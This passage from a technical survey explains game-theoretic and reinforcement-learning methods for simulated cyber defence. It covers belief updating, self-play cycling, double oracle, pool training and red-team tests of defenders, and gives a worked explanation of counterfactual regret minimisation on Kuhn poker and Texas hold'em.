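| **1%** | 11% | 0.4% |
| **20%** | 75% | 10% |

A defender that responds once its belief in an intrusion reaches 29% would wait after the spike if it assumed 1% and respond if it assumed 20%, although both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same alerts. If the attacker is actually aggressive, the defender that waits ignores an intrusion that is three times as likely as not. If the attacker is patient, the defender that responds disrupts customers for what is usually a false alarm.

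The defender's belief and both sides' strategies have to be worked out together, because the attacker's best time to break in depends on when the defender is likely to act, which depends on the defender's belief, which in turn depends on the attacker's strategy. In an equilibrium, the defender's belief is correct for the attacker's strategy, and neither side gains by changing its own strategy. If both sides are still learning, π keeps changing and old beliefs go out of date, which can make the strategies cycle.

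Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis point out in *Best-response play in partially observable card games* that an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent, although its payoff against a particular fixed opponent may be lower than the best possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, this guarantee holds even if the attacker departs from equilibrium and the defender's belief is wrong as a result.

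Defenders trained against a single scripted attacker have no such guarantee. McFadden and colleagues tested this in MiniCAGE with the two CAGE 2 attackers, B-line and Meander. B-line knows the route to its target, while Meander explores. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training attacker | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| **B-line** | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| **Meander** | −79.0 | −61.0 |
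| **Both** | −40.2 | −79.2 |

The defender trained only on B-line lost more than five times as many points against Meander, although the network and the available actions were the same. Some of that loss probably occurred because the defender had never practised the right responses, rather than because it misread the alerts. Against each attacker, a defender trained on both did worse than the specialist trained on that attacker but better than the other specialist.

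### What information is worth to each side

Galinkin's doctoral thesis at Drexel University, *Strategic reinforcement learning agents for autonomous cyber defense*, identifies four "fatal flaws" in research on automated defence. Three are assumptions about how much of the network's state is observable, what the attacker knows about the network, and what the defender knows about the attacker. The fourth is the assumption that the state space has a fixed size. Galinkin finds that partial observability significantly affects how both attacking and defending agents are designed in practice.

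*Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple game that gives a sense of how large that effect can be. The attacker takes over one machine per step and can leave at any time with one point for each machine taken. Every attack may trigger an alert, and false alerts also occur. The defender shuts everything down once the alerts reach a fixed limit, leaving the attacker with nothing. If an attack triggers an alert 10% of the time and false alerts occur on 20% of steps, the limit is two alerts.

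The table gives the attacker's average score over 400 combinations of these two rates.

| What the attacker knows | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Both alert rates and the current number of alerts** | 9.47 |
| **Both alert rates only** | 3.82 |
| **Neither, but it gets ten attempts to learn** | 2.38 |

Hiding the number of alerts cut the attacker's gain by about 60%, and hiding both the number and the rates cut it by 75%. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so its losses fell by the same percentages. The exact figures depend on the defender's fixed shutdown rule and could differ for a defender that adapted to the attacker's knowledge.

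This is a reason to question models in which the attacker sees everything. Hammar and colleagues justify that assumption because it is accurate for some insiders, defenders generally don't know what an attacker can see, and it makes the game easier to solve. But the assumption can also make a learned defender overreact.

*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) trained PPO attackers and defenders together on simulated networks of 50 machines. In one version the attacker saw only the machines it held and their neighbours, and in the other it saw everything the defender saw. The defender trained against the better-informed attacker did worse on average across the tests. It used 41.85% of its actions to restore machines, the most expensive measure, compared with 33.4% for the other defender. The researchers attribute this to overreaction to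 false alerts, and call the resulting loss the "price of pessimism".

Part of that penalty seems to come from imperfect learning. A true worst-case strategy cannot do worse against a less-informed attacker than against a well-informed one, because the well-informed attacker could always ignore what it knows. Yet in these tests the less-informed attacker did very well against the pessimistic defender, and better than the well-informed one. Training had apparently fitted the defender to one particular opponent without giving it a worst-case guarantee. Galinkin and colleagues report that the defender had settled into a strategy of limiting its losses, and that longer training made its results worse.

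The finding therefore doesn't refute worst-case planning in a game that researchers can solve accurately, such as the stopping game. It is a stronger warning for larger networks, where training may never find the worst-case strategy. Both defenders also did well against a scripted attacker they had not faced in training, which suggests that training against a learning opponent can prepare a defender for a simpler one.

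### How hard the problem is in theory

Computer scientists classify these problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows as a polynomial of their size, such as its square or cube. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but may take far more time. Problems in NEXP can have solutions that are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

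The table follows Garrido-Merchán, except for the row on opposing teams, which comes from Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity*. The table covers exact solutions when the rules and probabilities are known.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| **One agent that sees the state (discounted MDP)** | P-complete |
| **One agent with partial observations (POMDP), limited number of steps** | PSPACE-complete |
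| **The same, with no limit on steps** | Undecidable |
| **A team whose members see different things, with fewer steps than states** | NEXP-complete |
| **Two such teams competing, limited number of steps** | NEXP^NP-complete |
| **One attacker against one defender, zero-sum, neither forgetting anything** | Polynomial in the size of the game tree |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can solve every case. Discounting makes this less serious, because distant rewards hardly count. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps makes up about 0.5% of the largest possible return, so a planner can stop there and still come close to the best return. The problem remains hard even for policies that use no memory. Goldsmith and Mundhenk note that deciding whether a POMDP has a memoryless policy with positive expected reward is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm for it is known.

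Acting on incomplete observations is harder for a team because its members have no shared belief. The five defenders in CAGE 4 have this problem because each can send the others only one byte per step. If they could share every observation, the team could act as a single agent with partial observations.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask whether one of two opposing teams has strategies that earn a positive reward whatever the other team does. They prove this problem is hard for NEXP^NP, which is the class NEXP with the added ability to get instant answers to problems in NP. The proof needs at least two agents on each team, so it doesn't apply to a single attacker facing a single defender. Allen, in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, reaches the same class for competing teams under one definition of rational competition.

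The result for one attacker and one defender looks much more encouraging, but the game tree contains every possible course of the game. If each side has two actions and there are two possible alert readings, every step multiplies the number of branches by eight. The tree has over a billion branches after 10 steps and about a billion billion after 20.

*Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (2014) cites a proof that finding even a nearly optimal solution is NP-hard for partially observable stochastic games in general. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, give an algorithm that is guaranteed to get within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time, but that time can still be far too long.

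These hardness results all concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every problem of a given type. This is certain for NEXP, while for POMDPs it depends on the widely held belief that P and PSPACE differ. The results do not show that any particular network is hard to defend. The stopping game is a partially observable stochastic game, yet the defender had only seven numbers to learn because of the game's threshold structure, and training took about five hours. More generally, *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes how, when only one side lacks information, a planner can calculate upper and lower bounds on the value of each belief and gradually bring them together.

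The results also can't be used to predict how many practice games an RL agent will need. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes between the time it takes to compute a solution when the rules are known and the amount of experience it takes to learn when they aren't. An agent can learn the rules from more experience, but it still has to find a good strategy once it knows them.

An RL defender trained on an arbitrary network has no general guarantee of being close to optimal, however long it trains. Researchers such as Hammar and Stadler have proved stronger results, but their proofs rely on special features of the model. For example, a higher alert count must never be weaker evidence of an intrusion than a lower one. The network's owner has to check that the real network has these features before relying on such a guarantee.

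## What goes wrong when both sides keep learning?

Two learning players can fail to settle on a strategy even in rock-paper-scissors, which is far simpler than any network. Suppose one player starts with rock and the other with paper, and they take turns switching to the best response to the other's current move. The first player switches to scissors, the second then switches to rock, and after six switches both are back where they started. Each switch wins the next game, but neither player ever improves. The attacker and defender in the test by Hammar and colleagues cycled in the same way when each kept switching to a best response.

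In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who knows this. Any other deterministic rule, such as cycling through the three moves, loses just as badly because the opponent can predict each move. At equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability one third, and no opponent can win more than it loses on average against this strategy.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that certain methods based on value estimates can only produce deterministic policies, so they cannot represent a strategy that requires random choices. Policy gradient methods can produce randomised ones, but in simple self-play their strategies generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

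Changing the strategy in small steps doesn't fix this. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) ran gradual self-play on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps. Exploitability, measured as the sum of both players' possible gains, was 1.999 out of a maximum of 2, so each player had ended up with an almost completely predictable strategy.

### Why a bluff has no fixed value

Chess players do not need to randomise. Both see the board, so the value of a move depends only on the position and how play continues from it, not on what the player would have done in a different position. In poker, what a player would have done with different cards matters a great deal, because the opponent sees the bet but not the cards.

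A simplified game shows why. Two players each put one chip in the pot, and one of them, the bettor, draws a card equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. The bettor can show the card or bet another chip. If the bettor bets, the other player either folds and loses one chip, or calls, which puts two chips at stake for each player. The bettor always bets with a winning card, so their only decision is how often to bluff by betting with a losing one.

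| How often the bettor bluffs with a losing card | Opponent's response | Bettor's gain with a winning card | Bettor's gain with a losing card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | Always folds | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| **One time in three** | Calls two times in three | +1.67 | −1 | +0.33 |
| **Always** | Always calls | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Betting with a winning card earns one chip if the bettor never bluffs, because the opponent folds, and two if the bettor always bluffs, because the opponent calls. The value of the same bet therefore depends on what the bettor would have done with a losing card.

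At the equilibrium, shown in the middle row, one bet in four is a bluff, so the opponent loses one chip on average whether it calls or folds. Best responses would cycle here too. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent learns to fold, which makes bluffing profitable. Once the bettor bluffs every time, the opponent learns to call, which makes bluffing unprofitable.

A learning agent that estimates the value of a bluff from past rewards is measuring something that changes as the opponent adapts. Network decoys raise the same problem. A decoy server is most useful when the attacker expects most such servers to be genuine, so its value depends on how often the defender uses decoys.

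### How large the failure is

Savcı measured the failure in two small benchmark poker games. Kuhn poker has three cards and one betting round. Leduc hold'em has six cards, two betting rounds and 288 information sets. The table gives the exploitability each method reached.

| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive self-play** | 0.373 | 0.741 |
| **MMD**, which pulls the policy toward a fixed one | 0.538 | 0.552 |
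| **R-NaD**, which pulls it toward a periodic snapshot of itself | 0.301 | 0.227 |
| **GARIP**, which pulls it toward its own running average | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| **Fictitious play** with exact best responses | 0.043 | – |
| **Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR)** | – | 0.116 |

Each player in these games normally starts by putting in one chip. Each figure is the sum of both players' possible gains, so 0.373 means a worst-case opponent who alternated seats would gain about 0.19 chips per hand. The figures are already for the average strategy over training, so averaging alone did not fix naive self-play.

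The table is much weaker evidence about which of the other methods is best. Savcı used default settings, did not tune R-NaD for poker, and expects tuning to close much of its gap with GARIP. CFR had run for only 3,000 iterations, and its score falls to about 0.04 with more. MMD is pulled toward a fixed policy, which keeps it away from the true equilibrium unless the pull gradually weakens, and in these runs it did not. The two columns also can't be compared, because the Kuhn players were neural networks and the Leduc players were lookup tables.

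Self-play can also go wrong in games without hidden information. Savcı also trained players for board games in which both sides see everything, then froze each player and trained a new opponent to beat it. The new opponent won 79% of games against the naive self-play agent in Connect Four and 94% in Othello, but only 25% in Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess. GARIP's Connect Four player, trained with the same number of self-play updates as the naive agent, lost 43% of its games, so too little training does not fully explain the naive agent's result.

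### Answering the past instead of the present

Fictitious play, the approach behind Threshold Fictitious Self-Play, slows the cycling by having each player respond to the opponent's average past strategy. Suppose both players start with rock and break ties between equally good moves by switching. Their first ten moves are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. They still cycle through the three moves, but the runs get longer because each new move changes the average less. After ten rounds, the average is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. The best response to this mix gains only 0.1 per game, compared with 1 against a player who always chooses rock.

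In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average strategy approaches zero as the rounds continue. This guarantee does not cover the latest strategy, which may still be completely predictable. Rudolph and colleagues explain that an agent plays the average by picking one of its past policies at random before each game and following it to the end.

### Growing a pool of strategies

*Double oracle* also keeps past strategies, but it works out how often to use each one. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. When reinforcement learning does that job, researchers call the method *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). Each round has three steps:

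1. Play every attacker in the pool against every defender and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives an equilibrium mixture of attackers and one of defenders.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders and a new defender against the mixture of attackers, then add both to the pool.

The process stops when neither player's new policy does better than their existing mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the best response is paper. Once paper is added, both players choose it, so scissors is added next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no further addition helps.

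*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) notes that double oracle is certain to reach an equilibrium of the full game if each side has a finite number of policies, though that number may be enormous. The guarantee also requires exact best responses, which Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, describe as intractable in large network games. When RL approximates these responses, double oracle may stop because training failed to find a better attacker, even though one exists.

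### What each round costs

In both methods, finding one best response can mean solving an entire RL problem. Training a new attacker and a new defender in each of twelve rounds takes 24 runs. If each run took three days, as FOE-Dreamer's training did, doing them one after another would take 72 days. Rudolph and colleagues add that both methods can need many rounds.

Double oracle also has to fill in the payoff table. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, argue that this is the main bottleneck, because the table grows with the square of the number of policies on each side and each entry takes many simulated games. With 14 policies on each side, the table has 196 entries.

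Whether filling the table or training takes more computation depends on the simulator and the learning method. Figures from CAGE 4 suggest that training would take more there. Running those 196 pairs for 100 episodes each would take 19,600 episodes, while training a single KEEP defender takes around 50,000.

Lanier and colleagues reduce the cost of the table by simulating only some pairs and predicting the rest. This can work because an error matters only if it changes how good a policy looks against the opponents in the equilibrium mixture. If the pools contain n_D defenders and n_A attackers, and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of pairs that matter is:

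n_D × s_A + n_A × s_D − s_D × s_A

If each side has 21 policies and uses two of them, 80 of the 441 pairs include at least one policy in use. If each side uses 12, 360 pairs do, so the saving is much smaller.

The researchers tested this in two artificial games over twelve rounds, using 256 simulated episodes instead of the 784 needed for the full table. In one game, exploitability was 0.024 with the shortcut and 0.036 with the full table, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, the full table was clearly better, with exploitability of 0.045 compared with 0.082 for the shortcut.

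On two network-security simulators, the shortcut found the least exploitable mixtures when the budget was smallest. However, the researchers measured exploitability there only against policies already in small, fixed pools. They showed that they could solve the table on a small budget, but not whether a newly trained attacker could beat the resulting defender.

### Training attackers and defenders together

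Security researchers have combined double oracle with RL since at least *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), which used the combination to decide which alerts a defender should investigate first. Larger networks make each best response harder to learn. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulated defence game with hidden information, a player can act on any combination of devices at each step, so twenty devices allow more than a million combinations.

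Lanier and Vorobeychik handle this with a small neural network that scores every device and lets the player act only on the highest-scoring few. The number allowed grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so the method can run on networks of 20,000 devices. They report higher payoffs than leading alternatives on large networks. But an attacker restricted to a few devices might overlook the most damaging attack, which would make the defender look safer than it is.

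In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (2025), Palmer, Swaby and colleagues also say that double oracle requires a lot of computation for network defence. They add extra rewards to speed up the learning of each best response, and allow several learning methods to supply best responses so that the result depends less on any one method's weaknesses.

Dartmouth researchers try to avoid the long sequence of best responses by training both sides at once in CybORG, although they call such training "notoriously unstable". Their Nash Q-Network estimates the value of every pair of attacker and defender actions, finds an equilibrium of the resulting table, and trains both policies toward it. This method calls for caution when each side has private information because, as in the bluffing example, the value of an action also depends on what the player would do in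 situations outside that table.

*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* extended the CAGE 4 challenge so that attackers could learn too. Instead of RL, it used evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter and select from a population of strategies. When both teams evolved, their scores fluctuated and their best results were lower than when only one team evolved.

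Defenders can be expected to score lower against an improving opponent, so the lower scores do not show that they were worse. Some randomly generated defenders had already achieved a perfect score against the fixed attacker in the shortened 75-step episodes, which suggests that the fixed test was too easy. The researchers did not test the evolved teams against new opponents, so it is unclear whether learning together made the defenders more robust.

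### Training against a pool of attackers

An option that takes less computation is to train one defender against a varied pool of scripted attackers. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) does this in a game where an attacker and a defender compete for one resource over 100 steps. Each player earns one point for every step it controls the resource, and loses two points for taking control and one for checking who has it. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a player may not know that it has lost control.

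The researchers trained defenders with PPO against five kinds of attacker, then tested them on seven variants with different timing. Some defenders practised against every attacker equally. Others practised more against the attackers they had most trouble beating. A win meant controlling the resource for more than 50% or 70% of the game. One more defender trained against the attackers in sequence. The table gives average rewards.

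| Defender's training | Attackers used in training | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| **A separate specialist for each attacker** | 40.0 | – |
| **Mixed, with a 50% control target** | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| **Mixed, with a 70% control target** | 27.4 | 20.1 |
| **Mixed equally** | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| **One attacker after another** | 23.2 | 14.2 |

A defender trained on an equal mix of attackers received almost twice the reward against new variants as one trained on the attackers in sequence. The sequential defender scored 23.5 points against its final training attacker, close to the 23.7 scored by the specialist for that attacker. Against an attacker from earlier in the sequence, it scored only 9.2, compared with 42.0 for the specialist. Extra weighting with a 50% target improved on equal mixing, but a 70% target made results on new variants worse.

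These variants were still similar to the training attackers, and none of them learned. When Cadet and colleagues added earlier versions of the learning agent to the pool, the agent's performance against the scripted attackers fell. Two versions of the agent reached a stalemate, with both repeatedly checking the resource and retaking it. The researchers suspect that self-play would be more useful in a game with more possible actions.

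### Testing defenders against attackers they have never met

In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and several defenders separately before bringing them together. Their simulation modelled an emulated company network. The defenders practised against three simple attackers that explored the network at random or in a fixed search order. The defenders could shut down machines or restrict their connections, but doing so disrupted users.

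One RL defender trained with perfect alerts, and another trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts, which produced about three false alerts per step. The researchers compared both with a fixed rule that responded to every alert immediately. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Perfect alerts | Alerts with errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rule** | −6,147 | −61,653 |
| **RL, trained with perfect alerts** | −6,501 | −62,453 |
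| **RL, trained with errors** | −9,614 | −60,355 |
| **No action** | −81,009 | −81,336 |

Alert errors increased the fixed rule's losses tenfold, probably because it kept disabling healthy machines. Training an RL defender with alert errors helped, but it lost only about 2% less than the rule. With perfect alerts, the rule did better than either RL defender.

All the defenders then did significantly worse against the RL attacker, although the one trained with errors still had the best average score. That attacker had learned to reach its targets efficiently and had not trained against any of these defenders. An attacker could do even more damage if it were trained to beat a particular defender or designed for disruption, like the handwritten attacker that multiplied losses on CAGE 4. Nyberg and colleagues ran these tests only in simulation, so the size of the effect on the emulated network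 is unknown.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) trains an attacker directly against H-MARL Expert on CAGE 4. A language model sets the attacker's goals and a PPO policy chooses its actions. The paper reports that this combination was effective, but that language models alone could not sustain a multi-stage attack. The language models tested had at most 70 billion parameters, so the finding about language models alone may not apply to the strongest current ones.

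The attacker earns bonuses for making progress and following the language model's plan, as well as for lowering the defender's score, so it may miss the strategy that would hurt the defender most. The defender, H-MARL Expert, stays fixed throughout, so the test can reveal its weaknesses but not whether retraining would remove them or create new ones.

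## How does counterfactual regret minimisation work, and why did poker programs use it?

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) makes a small correction at every information set on each pass through a game, using a rule simple enough to apply by hand. It avoids the computationally demanding best responses that fictitious play and double oracle need in every round. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, every competitive Texas hold'em program for at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with some form of CFR.

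### Regret matching

A player's *regret* for an action is how much more it would have earned by taking that action instead, with the opponent's action unchanged. Suppose a player chooses scissors in rock-paper-scissors and loses to rock, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its regret is 1 for rock, which would have drawn, 2 for paper, which would have won, and 0 for scissors, which it played.

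In *regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far. The regrets here add up to 3, so the player next chooses rock with probability 1/3, paper with probability 2/3, and never scissors. The table continues the example for one more round, in which the player chooses paper and loses to scissors.

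| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regret from round 1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Strategy for round 2** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Regret from round 2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total regret** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Strategy for round 3** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A win produces negative regrets for the other actions, because they would have earned less. If any action has a positive total regret, regret matching never chooses an action whose total is negative. If none does, it chooses among all the actions with equal probability.

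*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) points out that always choosing the action with the highest regret would make the player predictable. Even with regret matching, the strategy for a single round can be very lopsided. But if both players use regret matching, their average strategies over all the rounds approach the equilibrium, which is to play each action one third of the time.

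### Regret at each information set

A poker player makes several decisions in a hand, so a strategy is a plan for every situation that might come up. In practice, there are far too many plans for regret matching to treat each one as a single action. Even Leduc hold'em, which has only 288 information sets, has more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic plans.

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced CFR in 2007 as a way around this. CFR keeps a separate regret total for each action at each information set, so Leduc hold'em needs only a few hundred totals. To calculate them, it first works out the *counterfactual value* of taking action a at information set I:

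v(I, a) = Σ π(h) × u(h, a)

The sum runs over the situations h in the information set, which in poker are the different hands the opponent might hold. The term u(h, a) is the player's average payoff if it takes action a in h and both sides then follow their current strategies. The weight π(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to h if the player did everything it could to get there.

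That "if" makes the value counterfactual. If π(h) also included the player's own probability of reaching h, a player that had stopped betting with weak cards would give zero weight to everything after such a bet, and would never find out whether it could improve its play there.

The value of the information set under the current strategy σ is the average over the available actions:

v(I) = Σ σ(I, a) × v(I, a)

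The *counterfactual regret* for an action is the difference between these two values, and CFR adds it to a running total R after each pass:

R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I)

Regret matching then turns the totals at each information set into the strategy for the next pass.

### Two passes through Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn devised to study bluffing, is small enough to show the whole procedure. The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player can pass or bet another chip, and the second player then has the same choice. After a bet, passing means folding and losing one chip, while betting means calling, and the higher card then wins two chips. If both players pass, the higher card wins one chip. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first player gets one more turn, to fold or call.

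The betting has four decision points, and the player acting can hold any of the three cards, so there are 12 information sets, six for each player. CFR starts with both players choosing each action with probability 1/2. The following calculation is for the first player's opening move when it holds the 1, which loses every showdown.

- **Bet.** The opponent folds half the time, for a gain of 1, and calls half the time, for a loss of 2. The average is −0.5.
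- **Pass.** The opponent passes half the time, for a loss of 1. Otherwise the opponent bets, and the first player folds or calls at random, for an average loss of 1.5. The overall average is −1.25.

The current strategy earns the average of these two figures, −0.875. Betting earns 0.375 more than that, and passing earns 0.375 less. The first player gets the 1 in a third of all deals, so the counterfactual regrets are a third of these differences, +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for passing. On the next iteration, the first player will always bet with the 1, which is a bluff.

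The weighting matters more at the first player's other decision with this card, after it has passed and the opponent has bet. Folding loses 1, calling loses 2, and the current strategy loses 1.5, so folding is better by 0.5. Multiplying this by the weight, which is 1/3 for the deal times 1/2 for the opponent's bet, gives a regret of about 0.083. The weight leaves out the first player's own probability of having passed, which is also 1/2. From now on, the player will fold here.

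In the same iteration, CFR makes similar updates at the other ten information sets. For example, when the second player holds a 2 or a 3, it switches to calling every bet and to betting whenever the first player passes.

Bluffing therefore loses more than passing on the second iteration, because the opponent always calls. A bet with the 1 loses 2, whereas passing and then folding loses 1. Passing is better than the current strategy by 1, or by 0.333 after weighting by the deal. The total regret for passing rises to 0.208, while the total for betting stays at 0.125. The first player will now bluff with probability 0.125 / 0.333, or 37.5%.

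At equilibrium, the first player bluffs with the 1 at most a third of the time, so this figure is already close. It will keep rising and falling as the opponent adapts, as strategies do when self-play cycles, but its average will settle.

### Why the average approaches equilibrium

A player's total regret for a whole game is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy in hindsight. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets, so minimising each of those regrets separately keeps the total low.

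This is because the gain from switching to any other strategy is a sum with one term for each information set. Each term is the regret for what the new strategy does there, multiplied by the probability that the strategy's own actions lead to that information set. This probability is at most 1, so the gain cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets.

The argument requires *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. Without it, one information set could contain situations that the player reaches through different actions of its own, and no single probability would apply to all of them. Treating a team as one player can break this condition. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, that player would have to forget what each team member privately saw.

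Low regret leads to equilibrium because the game is zero-sum. Suppose the first player has earned u per hand on average, and each player's average regret is at most a small number ε.

1. No fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than u + ε, so none can earn more than that against the opponent's average strategy.
2. Likewise, the second player cannot earn more than −u + ε against the first player's average strategy. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the first player's average strategy always earns it at least u − ε.
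3. When both use their average strategies, the first player therefore earns at least u − ε, and no switch can take it above u + ε. It can gain at most 2ε, and the same goes for the second player.

CFR weights this average towards passes on which the player's own actions were more likely to lead to the information set in question. The average matters because the strategy from the last pass has no such guarantee, and Neller and Lanctot say people misunderstand its role more often than anything else about CFR.

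The theorem also gives a rate. After T passes, a player's average regret is at most:

Δ × N × √A / √T

Here Δ (delta) is the difference between the best and worst payoffs, N is the number of the player's information sets, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving this limit takes four times as many passes. For Kuhn poker, with Δ = 4, N = 6 and A = 2, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 chips takes about 11.5 million passes. CFR usually converges much faster than this worst case.

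### What poker offers the method

CFR requires calculating what would have happened if the player had acted differently. A poker program can play out any alternative exactly because the rules are complete and every card has a known probability.

The hidden information is also limited. A Texas hold'em player gets two private cards from a deck of 52, which gives 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible pairs, and a program can easily store a probability for each one. Each hand ends after at most four rounds of betting, and the two-player game is zero-sum.

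Standard RL uses much less of this structure. A PPO agent that folds observes only the payoff from folding. It has to call in another hand to learn about calling, and the opponent's strategy may have changed by then. CFR evaluates both actions in the same pass, against the same opponent strategy. Brown and Sandholm list this among the features that distinguish CFR from the self-play methods used for Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

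Standard RL also lacks CFR's guarantee. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, state that most popular RL algorithms do not converge to good policies in imperfect-information games, in theory or in practice, though policy gradient methods can minimise regret with appropriate tuning. Recent head-to-head comparisons test how much this difference matters in practice.

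### Handling a game as large as Texas hold'em

Before CFR, the standard way to find an equilibrium was *linear programming*, a general method for optimising under constraints. It could handle games with up to about 100 million situations, according to *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016). Two-player limit hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size, has nearly 10¹⁸.

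Zinkevich and colleagues therefore solved an *abstraction*, a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical. In each betting round, they sorted the possible cards into ten groups according to how likely they were to win, with a bonus for cards whose prospects were more uncertain. This reduced the game to 1.65 trillion situations and 57 million information sets.

Even one full pass through a game of that size takes a long time, so the program used *sampling*. Each pass dealt one random combination of card groups and updated only the 6,378 information sets that could follow from it. After 200 million passes, the program had visited each situation fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet its strategy was close to equilibrium in the abstract game.

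Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals aim to win at least 50. After two billion passes, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability in the abstract game was 2.2 mbb. In the full game, the strategy beat two strong earlier programs by 55 and 36 mbb. It also won by 20 mbb against a version with only five card groups per round, which is evidence that a finer abstraction produces a stronger player.

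Later versions of CFR sample more of the game at random. In *external sampling*, the program updates one player at a time. It tries all of that player's actions, but only one random opponent action and one random deal of the cards. The calculation corrects for how often each situation comes up, so the sampled regrets are right on average.

### Forgetting early mistakes

CFR's early passes can slow it down because both players begin by acting at random. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of a player choosing between actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On the first pass, the random strategy earns about −333,333 on average. The actions worth 0 and 1 then each have a regret of about 333,333, and the two totals differ by only 1. Ordinary CFR has to make up that first regret in steps of less than 1, so it keeps choosing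 the action worth 0 for a very long time.

CFR+, an improved version, resets negative regret totals to zero after every pass. An action that once looked bad can then be played again as soon as it proves useful, without first having to offset a large negative total. This does not help in the three-action example, where the problem is a large positive total, and CFR+ takes 471,407 passes to settle on the best action. *Linear CFR*, which gives pass number t a weight of t, takes 970.

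*Discounted CFR* adjusts the weights separately for positive regrets, negative regrets and the average strategy. With one standard setting, it did better than CFR+ in every game that Brown and Sandholm tested.

### Cepheus solves limit hold'em

In 2015, a team at the University of Alberta used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em without grouping any cards by strength. Its program, Cepheus, made 1,579 full passes through the game over 68.5 days, using 4,800 processor cores. Compression reduced the storage needed for the regrets and strategies from 262 terabytes to about 11.

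Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 mbb. To judge whether this was low enough, the team imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Even after those hands, about 61 million in total, luck would affect the results too much for anyone to say with 95% confidence that Cepheus was beatable.

The team directly calculated how much Cepheus would lose to a worst-case opponent, which is stronger evidence than any match result. They also tested older programs against Cepheus and found that many highly exploitable ones lost only slowly.

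### Re-solving during play

No-limit hold'em lets players choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of decision points to more than 10¹⁶⁰, too many to store a strategy for each. Coarse abstraction leaves serious weaknesses. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a simple method for finding weaknesses could win more than 3,000 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand from leading abstraction-based programs, which is more than they would have lost by folding every hand.

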